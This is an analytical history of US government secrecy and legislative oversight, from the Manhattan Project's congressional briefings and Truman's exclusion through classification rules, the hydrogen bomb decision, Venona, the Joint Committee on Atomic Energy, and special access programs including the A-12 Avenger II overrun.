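The seven briefed legislators learned of the bomb more than a year before the United States used it. They had the authority to cut or delay the money, or to make it conditional on an independent review or on telling more of their colleagues. They could also have refused to keep others quiet. The War Department needed their help, which gave them leverage that an engineer like Brewster never had, but there is no sign that any of them used it.

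They were poorly equipped to judge what they heard. Rayburn later said he had never heard of Bush before the meeting. Thomas wrote in a memoir that the word "fission" was new to him and that the size of the secret astonished him. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going, so he had little chance to bring a physicist.

Bush defended this arrangement in a 1949 book. He argued that successful politicians are good at knowing whom to trust, and that Congress paid for the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. Much of Congress works roughly this way, in secret or not. But the arrangement depends on the last person trusted knowing the program well, and Stimson may not have, since Groves recalled no dealings with him until after the briefings.

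Pry rejects as a myth the idea that Congress played no role in the Manhattan Project, and credits the seven with overseeing its appropriations. He is right that the project needed them, though "overseeing" seems too strong a word for getting the money approved and stopping questions about it. They may have effectively controlled the budget, but they had much less control over how the military would use the bomb, which Congress does not normally decide in a spending bill.

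There was a serious case for telling so few legislators. Congress debates spending in public, and Germany might have inferred from an open debate over billions of dollars for atomic research that the United States thought a bomb was possible. Rayburn told a historian that he once caught one of the seven briefed legislators talking to a reporter, who had apparently learned about the hidden money. Rayburn took the reporter aside and appealed to the reporter's patriotism to keep the story out of print, and no article appeared. Edmondson suspects the story is simplified, but if it is roughly right, even this small group leaked, and a larger one would probably have been riskier.

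This argument supports keeping the project's purpose out of the *Congressional Record*. It is less clear that the argument required excluding the senior House appropriators, whom Patterson himself wanted Stimson to consult by February 1945. It does very little to justify keeping the secret from a vice president.

### Truman as senator, vice president and president

In 1943 Harry Truman, a senator from Missouri, led a committee investigating waste in war production. The committee became interested in a plant near Pasco, Washington, which was the Hanford plutonium works. Truman had asked its managers to testify, according to *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009). Stimson telephoned him on June 17. Michael Stoff printed a transcript of the call in his 1991 documentary history of the project, and *Truman* (2005) reproduces an excerpt.

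Stimson said that the plant was part of a very important secret development and that he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. This was far from true, since the Top Policy Group alone had six members. Before Stimson had finished explaining, Truman said, "Whenever you say that to me, that's all I want to hear." He mentioned that his committee had written because it could not understand why someone was moving machinery to Pasco from an unused plant in Minneapolis. Stimson began to answer, but Truman told him that an assurance was enough.

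Secrecy and Truman's deference both stopped this inquiry. He had the authority to investigate and a sensible question about waste, but he dropped the matter in a conversation of a few minutes. His committee may have been more persistent. According to Patterson's War Department memorandum, the committee at one point decided to visit Pasco, and the department refused. The newspaper report of a planned Senate investigation, which censors had withdrawn in late 1943, also suggests that the committee remained interested after the call.

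Truman became vice president in January 1945. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had known about the atomic research since July 1941, according to the National Constitution Center. Nobody gave Truman a similar briefing. Who knew therefore depended on Roosevelt, not on the office. Truman presided over a Senate in which four members, two of them Republicans, knew more about the bomb than he did. He was also next in line to take charge of it, and did so when Roosevelt died on April 12.

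Truman heard a little about the bomb soon after taking office, and wrote in his diary that the country was perfecting an explosive great enough to destroy the world. Stimson then wrote to him asking to meet about a highly secret matter (DocsTeach reproduces the letter). On April 25 he and Groves gave Truman his first full briefing. Stimson brought three pages on the bomb's possible effects on civilization and international relations, and Groves brought 23 on the science, the plants, the costs and the plans for using it.

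The meeting lasted 45 minutes at most, and Wellerstein doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much unfamiliar material in that time. Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Truman had once investigated wasteful war spending, but to Groves's relief he showed no concern about the money.

Truman now had the authority to change anything about the project, and the bombing of Hiroshima was still 103 days away, but the plans were far advanced. Groves told him in the memorandum that the first bomb should be ready about August 1, that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and that the first members of a specially trained air group were about to leave for their overseas base. Groves also told him that the Soviet Union had been trying since early 1943 to learn about the project, partly through espionage, while for most of that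 time Truman had known only that there was something at Pasco he should not ask about.

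## Secrecy becomes permanent, 1946–1997

A few days after Hiroshima, the US government published a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. Even scientists who had built the bomb learned things from it that compartmentalization had kept from them. It also set the limit of what people could safely discuss. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, the historian of science Shapin (2021) writes that American government secrets had been temporary before the Manhattan Project. After the war, Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent by law, and presidents did much the same for other secrets by executive order.

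### Information that is secret from its creation

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The act moved the project's plants and laboratories to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five commissioners. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

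Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it or writes it down, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers later called Restricted Data "born secret". It stays secret until officials decide to release it, and the restrictions apply to people outside the government too. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face penalties up to life imprisonment or death.

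This caused trouble almost at once, because physicists with no connection to the bomb project began publishing popular articles based on open scientific literature. Censoring an article would confirm that it contained real secrets, and approving one would seem to vouch for its contents, so the AEC often settled on "no comment". The physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes a later case (Bernstein, in *Secrets*). In 1969 Keith Brueckner, who was working with a private company on fusion power, applied for three patents and learned that the government considered his work classified. Weapons scientists had already had similar ideas in secret, but Brueckner could argue that he had thought of them independently and perhaps first. Brueckner and the government eventually compromised.

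Congress chose this system because many members believed that other countries could build a bomb only if American knowledge leaked. Scientists told them that much of that knowledge was already published, that Soviet scientists would soon work out the rest, and that sweeping secrecy would slow American research. A 1946 government report proposed controlling uranium instead, since thousands of tons of ore are harder to hide than information. Klaus Fuchs's arrest in 1950 seemed to settle the argument in favor of secrecy, although he had been authorized to see the design information he passed on.

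Need-to-know also outlasted the war. Bernstein spent the summer of 1957 at Los Alamos with a high-level clearance, and for the first few days nobody told him anything, including what he was supposed to work on. Later a senior colleague took him to see a bomb awaiting its test in Nevada and handed him a plutonium core. Bernstein heard a vacuum pump running near the bomb and wondered why, but he did not ask because he had no need to know.

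### Who may classify, and who may declassify

Apart from nuclear information, American classification rests mainly on presidential orders. In 1951 Truman extended the military's system to civilian agencies, and several later presidents replaced the rules with their own. As of late 2026, Obama's 2009 order appears to be the most recent general one. A president can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress, but changing the definition of Restricted Data takes a new law.

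Under Obama's order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they formally designate may decide that new information is secret. There were roughly 2,000 of these "original" classifiers in the mid-2010s. Far more people classify "derivatively", by copying or summarizing secret information and carrying over its marking. In its 1997 *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, estimated that about two million federal officials and one million people in industry could classify information. Shapin gives 53,425 original decisions and 52.8 million derivative ones for 2015, or nearly a thousand derivative decisions for each original one.

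Far fewer people can declassify information. That power belongs to the official who made the original decision, that person's successor or supervisor, and others whom the agency head authorizes in writing. Historically valuable records are supposed to be declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can claim exemptions. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically. The Department of Energy, which inherited responsibility for it from the AEC, decides what to release and needs the Defense Department's agreement for some military information.

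### Why officials classify too much

An analyst who writes a memo drawing on a Secret report may lose her clearance, and with it her job, if she leaves a sentence unmarked and it turns out to be sensitive, but almost nobody will complain if she marks the memo Secret. Any benefit of openness would go mostly to people she will never meet. Obama's order tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt, and allows punishment for deliberate over-classification, but nearly all the personal risk still comes from classifying too little.

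Declassification requires someone to review old records, and the Moynihan Commission accepted that agencies would always feel they had more important work. In 1997 the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old. The commission also found that officials had come to cite the protection of intelligence "sources and methods" almost automatically to justify secrecy, even for information from published sources.

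Only people with access can judge how much of this secrecy is unnecessary, and many of them have reasons to defend their own decisions. The commission considered some of it necessary and wanted strict protection for, among other things, human sources whose exposure could get them killed. It argued that officials would keep secrets better if there were fewer of them, partly because they would take the markings more seriously. It reported that loyal officials routinely leaked classified information to win policy disputes, giving "a huge advantage to the least scrupulous players".

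### How many people hold clearances

On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning the government had briefed them and they could see secrets. The others had passed their investigations but did not need access at the time. The number of eligible people had peaked at about 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

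Newer figures are harder to use. A commercial job site's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* gives figures from a later ODNI report, for fiscal year 2023: about 1.26 million people eligible for Top Secret and 2.4 million for lower levels. Official charts for 2026 cover only the Defense Department and leave out four of its intelligence agencies. The trade publication ClearanceJobs reads them as showing about 5.5 million eligible people early in fiscal year 2026.

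| Date | Population | Eligible | In access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Whole government | 5.1 million | — |
| October 2019 | Whole government | 4.24 million | 2.95 million |
| Fiscal year 2023 | Whole government | about 3.7 million | — |
| Early fiscal year 2026 | Most of the Defense Department | about 5.5 million | 2.2–2.4 million |

One department cannot have more cleared people than the whole government, so these counts must use different methods. The defense figures include people who have left but are still eligible, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Congress's auditors also found that 63 percent of the 305 ODNI clearance statistics they checked, from seven agencies, were inaccurate or incomplete, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Many of those statistics measured how long clearances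 took, but some were headcounts.

The number of people in access, probably between two and three million, better indicates how many can see secrets. It is a poor guide to how many know any one secret, because need-to-know still applies and special access programs exclude most cleared people.

### Weber's officials and Moynihan's regulators

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a more general reason for officials to like secrecy in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. He argued that officials gain power over their political masters through expertise and through facts that only they can see in the files, and that they can increase this power by hiding what they know and intend. Weber accepted that diplomacy and war sometimes require secrecy, but thought officials extended it well beyond those needs. He called the "official secret" a specific invention of bureaucracy. He also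 wrote that because a badly informed parliament is weak, officials resist its attempts to learn things from its own experts.

This motive goes further than the analyst's caution, because Weber's officials gain from a secret even when nobody would punish them for revealing it. The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice. When an agency withholds a report, it may be protecting its power, or its staff may be afraid of making a mistake.

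In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), Moynihan drew on Weber to describe secrecy as a form of regulation. Ordinary regulation controls what citizens do, while classification controls what they may know. Agencies once issued ordinary rules that had the force of law but were hard for people to find. In 1935 Congress required agencies to publish these rules, and in 1946 it set general procedures for making them. Nobody publishes a list of the facts that classification covers. Moynihan called secrecy "the ultimate mode of regulation" because people do not know that it applies to them.

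The comparison is useful but imperfect. The orders are public, so anyone can read the general rules, but officials apply them in secret.

The commission included the conservative senator Jesse Helms as well as Moynihan, a Democrat, and its report was unanimous. Its main proposal was a law under which

- officials would weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything;
- secrets would expire after ten years unless the agency renewed them;
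- secrets older than 30 years would survive only if release would do demonstrable harm;
- nobody could use the law as authority to withhold information from Congress.

The commission's four congressional members introduced the Government Secrecy Act in both houses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but the bill never became law. Twenty years later, in testimony published by Unredacted, a blog about government secrecy, a witness told a congressional hearing that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out. One exception was a national center to coordinate declassification, which Obama created by executive order.

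### The hydrogen bomb debate, 1949–1950

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1953 that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy". As Shapin quotes him, Dahl reasoned that the people who influence a policy can hardly outnumber those with the information to act. The 1950 decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb is a good test of his claim because the participants disagreed strongly and the public knew almost nothing about their debate until near the end.

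The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet had a workable design. The AEC sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. The eight who attended the October meeting all opposed a crash program. Most of them objected that such a weapon would have no natural limit to its destructiveness and would mainly kill civilians. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information to state its policy publicly.

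The AEC's commissioners then split three to two against the crash program. The Joint Chiefs of Staff favored pursuing the weapon, as did Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the small committee that oversaw the AEC. Truman asked three people to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. On January 31, 1950, they met him for about seven minutes. Lilienthal still had doubts. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead, announcing the decision that day.

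The bodies that took a formal part had 39 members between them:

| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | 9 |
| AEC commissioners | 5 |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 18 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff and their chairman | 4 |
| Acheson and Johnson | 2 |
| Truman | 1 |
| **Total** | **39** |

Laboratory scientists, military officers, diplomats and staff also took part in the debate, bringing the total to perhaps 100 people, by a rough estimate. Very few of them had effective control, and Truman may have been the only one who could have stopped the program.

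The secret partly leaked in November 1949, when Edwin Johnson, a senator on the Joint Committee, mentioned the hydrogen bomb on television while complaining that scientists wanted to give secrets away. Newspapers gradually picked up the story, and the resulting public pressure made it harder for Truman to decide quietly or to wait. But the public did not hear the arguments against building the bomb, because the scientists who had made them could not repeat them publicly.

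The debate widened only after the decision. Within days, twelve physicists publicly urged the United States to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote about the weapon for *Scientific American*. Bernstein, who knew him well, considered him extremely careful about Restricted Data. The AEC nevertheless considered it revealing that Bethe was writing about the subject, and had several thousand copies of the magazine and the printing plates destroyed.

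The government had a reasonable case for keeping the debate closed. Soviet leaders would have learned from a public argument that American experts thought a hydrogen bomb might be possible and were uncertain how to build it. Even after an open debate, a president would probably have made the final decision with a few advisers, so hierarchy explains the seven-minute meeting at least as well as secrecy does. More openness might not have changed the outcome, since polls soon afterward found that most Americans favored the weapon. But it would have let the weapon's opponents seek allies in Congress and among other scientists before the decision. These opponents were the government's own expert advisers, and most of them had asked it to make some information public.

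### Was Truman told about Venona?

Venona was a US Army program to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. The codebreakers could read some of them because Soviet staff had reused code pages meant to be used only once. The messages revealed Soviet spies in the American government and at Los Alamos. They also appeared to implicate Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, and Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official. Truman publicly dismissed the accusations against both men.

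Moynihan concluded that nobody had told Truman about the decryptions. His main evidence was an internal FBI memorandum of October 18, 1949. It reports that Admiral Earl Stone, the new head of the armed forces' codebreaking agency, wanted to inform Truman and the director of the CIA, and that Brigadier General Carter Clarke "vehemently disagreed". Clarke said that General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed with him and would "personally assume the responsibility" of advising the president if the contents of the decryptions warranted it.

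The memorandum shows that officers thought they could decide whether the president needed to know. But it is an FBI agent's record of what Clarke said about Bradley's position, and Bradley may have told Truman later.

In *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000), the deputy CIA historian Michael Warner reports that the FBI sent the White House its identification of White as a spy in October 1950, "in a carefully paraphrased form". The message went to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's top intelligence adviser. Warner doubts that it explained the codebreaking, and nobody has found a copy. Souers met privately with Truman on November 4, but by then Truman was worried about Chinese soldiers in Korea and an approaching congressional election, and had just survived an assassination attempt. Warner thinks Souers probably did not raise the matter, and that Truman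 was probably never told of the messages about White.

The historians Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued the opposite in a 2002 book. The columnist Robert Novak summarized their case in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003). By their account, Clarke told Truman about the codebreaking in June 1945, and Truman said it sounded "like a fairy story". Bradley supposedly kept Truman informed from 1948 and told him in 1950 that Venona had identified Hiss and White.

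All of this comes from Oliver Kirby, who had worked on the Soviet messages. Kirby told Novak that he was "absolutely sure" Truman knew the names, but he had never spoken to Truman himself. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman on June 4, 1945. But the Army's first real breakthrough came in 1946, so Clarke could hardly have described decrypted messages revealing a large spy network in 1945. Clarke may have told Truman about an early effort to decrypt the messages, and Kirby may later have remembered the results of that effort as part of the conversation.

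The evidence favors Moynihan and Warner but does not settle the question. Truman may well have received a conclusion from Venona without learning where it came from. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had been sending him allegations about White since 1945, and without the source Truman could not have distinguished a decrypted Soviet cable from another informer's accusation. If Kirby is right, Truman knew enough and chose not to believe it, and secrecy explains little.

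The Americans had good reason to restrict knowledge of Venona, since the Soviets would change their codes if they heard of it. But Shapin notes that Soviet spies had already told Moscow. William Weisband, an Army employee, did so in 1948, and the Americans found out in 1950. If Truman was never told, Soviet intelligence knew about the program while the American president did not.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

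The same law that created Restricted Data gave a few members of Congress a right to know about it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both houses, and it later gained the power to authorize the AEC's spending. It also had its own staff with security clearances.

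In an early case, members of Congress gained influence just by learning about a secret agreement. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. The senior members of the committee learned this only in 1947, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg was furious. The administration then negotiated a new arrangement with Britain, which gave up its veto in January 1948. The senators had gained no new formal powers, but they could now object to the agreement, and the administration badly needed Vandenberg's support for foreign aid.

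The committee also found a danger that the executive branch had tolerated. In late 1960 some of its members and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured bases in Europe where American nuclear weapons were ready for allied forces to use. At one base they saw bombs mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American sentry. The committee urged the new Kennedy administration to tighten control, and Agnew helped promote electronic locks that required a code to arm a weapon. In 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe. The legislators had a physicist with them and could see the weapons for themselves, unlike someone who hears an official's account in a closed briefing.

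The committee was worse at questioning whether the country needed more weapons or reactors. In 1949 McMahon pressed for the hydrogen bomb harder than most of the officials he oversaw, and in later years the committee usually wanted the AEC to do more. Members served for long periods and often came from states with nuclear plants or laboratories. Colleagues outside the committee could not see the same documents, so they tended to defer to it. Weber had described officials using secrets against a parliament, but here secrecy gave some members of Congress an advantage over the others.

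In its early years, the committee oversaw the weapons program without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. It was legally entitled to the number but chose not to ask, because members feared a leak.

By the 1970s, critics inside and outside Congress thought the Joint Committee was too close to the nuclear industry. In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC, separating the regulation of civilian reactors from the promotion of nuclear energy. In 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee and divided its work among several other committees.

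For thirty years, a very small group shared control of a secret program, and not all of its members answered to the president. Secrecy kept the group small, but Congress had chosen to include its own members and to give them staff and power over legislation. The arrangement probably made the executive more accountable to the committee's 18 members. It did much less for the rest of Congress, who could learn what the committee knew only if the committee or the AEC chose to tell them.

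## Special access programs: secrets kept from cleared officials

Special access programs (SAPs) exclude even most people who hold security clearances. An official with a Top Secret clearance who reviews weapons costs may be unable to see a particular program's bills or even learn that the program exists.

### How a program starts and who gets in

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows this protection when information is exceptionally vulnerable or threatened and ordinary security would not be enough, or when a statute requires it. The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out the procedure:

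1. A senior official, such as the head of a military department, asks the Pentagon's central SAP office to open a project.
2. Within 45 days the official submits a plan. It describes the secret in plain language, explains why ordinary security is insufficient, and says when the protection should end.
3. The directors of the department's various SAP offices review the plan. They try to fit the information into an existing program if they can.
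4. The deputy secretary of defense decides whether to create a program for anything "new and novel". The central office can make smaller additions itself if the other directors agree.
5. A project with no decision after 210 days ends, unless it gets a waiver.

Once a year, a committee of 20 senior Defense Department officials, chaired by the deputy secretary, reviews whether each program still needs protection.

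There are three kinds of program:

- **Acknowledged:** the government admits that the program exists but keeps the details secret.
- **Unacknowledged:** nobody may confirm the program's existence to a person without access. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, gives the example of Timber Wind, a nuclear-rocket project that was once in this group.
- **Waived:** an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from normal reporting to Congress.

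In Pozen's terms, an acknowledged program is usually a shallow secret, while the others can be very deep.

Someone already in a special access program must nominate each candidate and explain why she needs the information. Besides the usual clearance and secrecy agreement, she may have to take a lie-detector test. Under the policy, officials are to admit only "the minimum number of personnel necessary".

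### The military case

Some military advantages disappear once an enemy understands them. A stealth aircraft avoids radar through its shape and materials, so an adversary who learned the details early could start building a radar to detect it before the first squadron was ready. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft from 1981, acknowledged its existence in 1988, and used it against Baghdad in 1991. A Top Secret marking alone might not have protected it for so long, since one spy among the many thousands of cleared people would have been enough to expose it.

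But commanders cannot plan to use a weapon they have never heard of. The 2024 rules therefore direct officials who expect a secret capability to be useful within 36 months to inform military planners. John Plumb, a senior Pentagon space official, said that moving information from special access to Top Secret "brings massive value to the warfighter" (ExecutiveGov, *John Plumb on DOD's Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs*).

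Stricter limits on access do not always mean better security. In *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986), GAO, Congress's auditor, found that Lockheed managed its regular classified documents well, with government inspections twice a year, but its special access documents poorly.

### What Congress hears

Congress wrote its own rights into law in December 1987. Section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the secretary of defense to report to the "defense committees", meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses and the appropriators' defense subcommittees:

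- By February 1 each year, the secretary must list new programs, justify them, estimate their cost and identify similar programs that already exist.
- By March 1, the secretary must give the total budget request for all SAPs. For each program, the report must include a brief description, milestones, past spending and estimated future costs.
- The department may not start a program until it has notified the committees and 30 days have passed.

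The 30-day rule took effect in October 1991. It gives the committees time to object or threaten a program's funding, but the program does not need their approval. The Pentagon's instruction mentions the wait only for new "umbrellas", the broadest groupings of programs, and the department expects these to be rare. The department also notifies the committees when it changes what existing programs protect.

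The two annual reports may well have continued after December 31, 2021, the end date given in a note in the U.S. Code. The code's *Special access programs* section still contained the reporting requirement in August 2026, and the Pentagon's 2024 rules still require officials to prepare reports for Congress.

The secretary can leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee. The waiver clause does not cover the 30-day notice, so the committees should still receive one for a waived program. However, the law does not specify what the notice must contain, and Pentagon rules allow only the committees' leaders and a few staff to know the details.

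The number of legislators entitled to know therefore falls sharply:

| Type of program | Legislators entitled to know | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Open program | 535 | 100% |
| SAP with normal reporting | about 170 | about 32% |
| Waived SAP | 8–12 | about 2% |

The middle figure is a rough count of the committees' current members. FAS counts eight people with access to waived programs, the leaders of the four full committees. The statute also lists the two defense subcommittees, whose leaders could bring the total to 12. The intelligence committees' leaders can also see waived programs, but only those related to intelligence. The group with access to waived programs is different from the Gang of Eight, which hears about covert action.

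Even with normal reporting, legislators get little help from staff. Each committee is allowed one staff member from each party with access to all the non-waived programs it oversees, and members' personal staff can't have access. For waived programs, only the staff directors and one security manager per committee may have access alongside the leaders.

A chair of one of these committees who dislikes a waived program can try to remove its money from a bill. But like the seven legislators briefed on the atomic bomb, the committees' leaders can't tell most of their colleagues why they object and may have no expert to consult.

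Other agencies have similar rules, with some important differences:

- **Nuclear weapons:** the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* covers the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its head can waive even the 30-day wait.
- **Other civilian agencies:** under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*, a waiver does not restrict the information to committee leaders. The agency must still give it to the congressional leadership and the committees that oversee it. Intelligence agencies are outside this rule.
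- **Similar Pentagon programs:** the U.S. Code's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* covers programs with comparable access limits that are not formally SAPs. The secretary can start one immediately to avoid exceptionally grave harm, but must notify the committees within ten days. Since December 2021 this section has also barred the secretary and the director of national intelligence from reducing the defense committees' access to classified programs.

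### The A-12 Avenger II, 1988–1991

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber that would fly from aircraft carriers. It was a special access program from the beginning. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the Navy signed a development contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988. The target price was $4.379 billion and the ceiling was $4.777 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above the ceiling. They promised eight test aircraft, with the first to fly in June 1990. The Navy planned to buy 858 aircraft in all, and GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990) put the cost at $74.3 billion.

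The companies soon had trouble. They were inexperienced with the advanced composite materials the aircraft needed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). They were also competing on another fighter and seemed reluctant to share technology with each other. Their schedule allowed nine months from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal.

Officials with access to the program noticed the rising costs in 1989. In March and July a Navy cost analyst warned the program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, that the contract might exceed its ceiling by as much as $200 million. Elberfeld reported a lower figure to his superiors. In October the Pentagon comptroller's staff drafted a budget decision projecting a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. The Navy secretary and John Betti, the undersecretary of defense for acquisition, disagreed with the draft,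 which never reached the deputy secretary.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of four major aircraft programs in December 1989, and Betti's deputy arranged for the department's cost analysts to see the A-12's records for it. Abba (2026), in *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, recalls that one of his fellow analysts was given access on March 26, 1990, and that same day told their boss, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle compared the companies' monthly cost reports with those for earlier aircraft at the same stage. Within a day or two, he estimated that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late.

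Cheney heard about this only in passing. At a briefing on March 28 an official mentioned a possible overrun of "a few hundred million", and on April 5 he put it at $1 billion. Betti did not emphasize it. When he called the companies on April 13, General Dynamics predicted an overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said it could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas predicted none. Four days later Betti wrote to Cheney that the A-12 had some cost and schedule risk, but left out his own staff's estimate. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Betti had failed to notify Cheney of the estimate. That fairly describes the memo but leaves out the two briefings.

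On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay within the ceiling. He also cut the planned purchase to 620 aircraft.

Eight days later the companies admitted to Elberfeld that they would very probably exceed the ceiling. He recommended briefing Gerald Cann, the Navy's top acquisition official, candidly. Rear Admiral John Calvert, who supervised the program, did not want to bring Cann a problem without a solution, because Cann "may give me a solution I may not like". Elberfeld's briefing shrank to two pages and then to one, and Calvert finally told him not to bring it. Elberfeld said nothing at the meeting with Cann, which was about buying the first production aircraft. On May 31 the Navy ordered six for $1.198 billion. The next day the companies formally told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb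 the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some specifications.

Congress then learned of the problems from news reports, but official figures came slowly. GAO found that the Pentagon's June status report did not reach Congress until October 29, after both houses had passed the defense spending bill and adjourned.

Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led an inquiry and concluded in November 1990 that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. The Navy secretary censured and reassigned two officers and asked a third to retire early, and Betti resigned in December. By January 1991 the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight and 18 months behind schedule. Cheney asked how much more it would cost, and nobody could tell him. He refused to rescue the program, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7.

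The companies sued, arguing among other things that the Navy had withheld knowledge they needed to build a stealth aircraft. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve that argument without exposing state secrets and should therefore leave the two sides where they had been before the lawsuit. The parties settled in 2014.

### Secrecy or ordinary concealment?

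Christle's office routinely checked the costs of large contracts but could not check the A-12's because the program was so highly classified. The office already had the analysts and methods, and the companies were already writing monthly reports. When the office got access, it found the problem almost at once. This is strong evidence that access limits delayed an independent warning, probably by several months and perhaps by more than a year.

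The delay also made the warning less persuasive. Betti told investigators that he considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the program only because he had been unable to see its data for the previous two years.

Secrecy also caused other safeguards to fail. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program never sent Navy headquarters a standard oversight report because the software for preparing it was on a computer in an uncleared building. When government cost analysts visited General Dynamics, security rules required them to leave their notes with the company they were checking. The company lost one set and later concluded that the notes had contained nothing classified.

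But the people who did most to hide the problems were on the access list. Elberfeld, Calvert and the companies knew about them, and the comptroller's staff had known enough to warn of an overrun in 1989. Even after Christle got access, Betti relied on assurances, although he had three weeks before Cheney's testimony to check the estimate. Abba, who admired Christle and worked for him for many years, accepts that managers often ignore cost data in ordinary programs too.

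So secrecy explains much of why the independent analysts came late, but ordinary career and financial incentives better explain why people hid or discounted the bad news. Secrecy made this easier by leaving fewer outsiders who could contradict the program's managers. It also weakened Cheney, who had the authority to cancel the A-12 and was willing to use it, but in April 1990 defended it to Congress with figures that his own department's analysts thought were wrong.

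### Access to everything

In July 2010 the *Washington Post* series *Top Secret America*, by Dana Priest and William Arkin, reported that only a handful of senior Defense Department officials, known as "Super Users", were entitled to know about all the department's secret activities. But one of them told the reporters, "I'm not going to live long enough to be briefed on everything." Another described sitting in a small dark room, forbidden to take notes, while program after program appeared on a screen, until he shouted for it to stop because he was not remembering any of it. James Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, said that only God could see all the special access programs.

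Compartments can therefore leave nobody in control of the whole. Each program may have a capable manager, but two programs may be paying for the same invention, or one may depend on something another is about to cancel. Only someone with access to both can notice. The deputy secretary has authority over all the programs but not enough time to understand each one.

No one could master every program in a department this large, even if all of them were open. But a busy superior could ask any competent person to look into a conflict between two open programs. When both are special access programs, the superior must first find someone with access to both, or arrange for someone to get it.

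The 2024 rules are meant to reduce the problem. They group similar secrets together, and a person with access to a group normally gets access to the programs under it. Each year, the deputy secretary also approves a list of positions whose holders may see everything. This should help the central office find duplicated work, but the people on the list will have no more time to read than before.

### Checking that nothing is hidden

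If even senior officials can't keep track of the known programs, showing that there are no others is harder still. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, testified under oath to a House subcommittee that people had told him about a decades-old secret program to recover and copy crashed craft of nonhuman origin. He said officials had denied him access to it. In March 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects reported that it had found no evidence for such claims. It concluded that people had mistaken real but unrelated secret programs for alien ones and had repeated one another's stories. The office said it had full access to the relevant programs.

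Grusch's claims were mostly secondhand, and the Pentagon's explanation is far more likely. But most legislators could not check that explanation themselves. They had to trust that the investigators knew where to look and that everyone the investigators asked had answered honestly.

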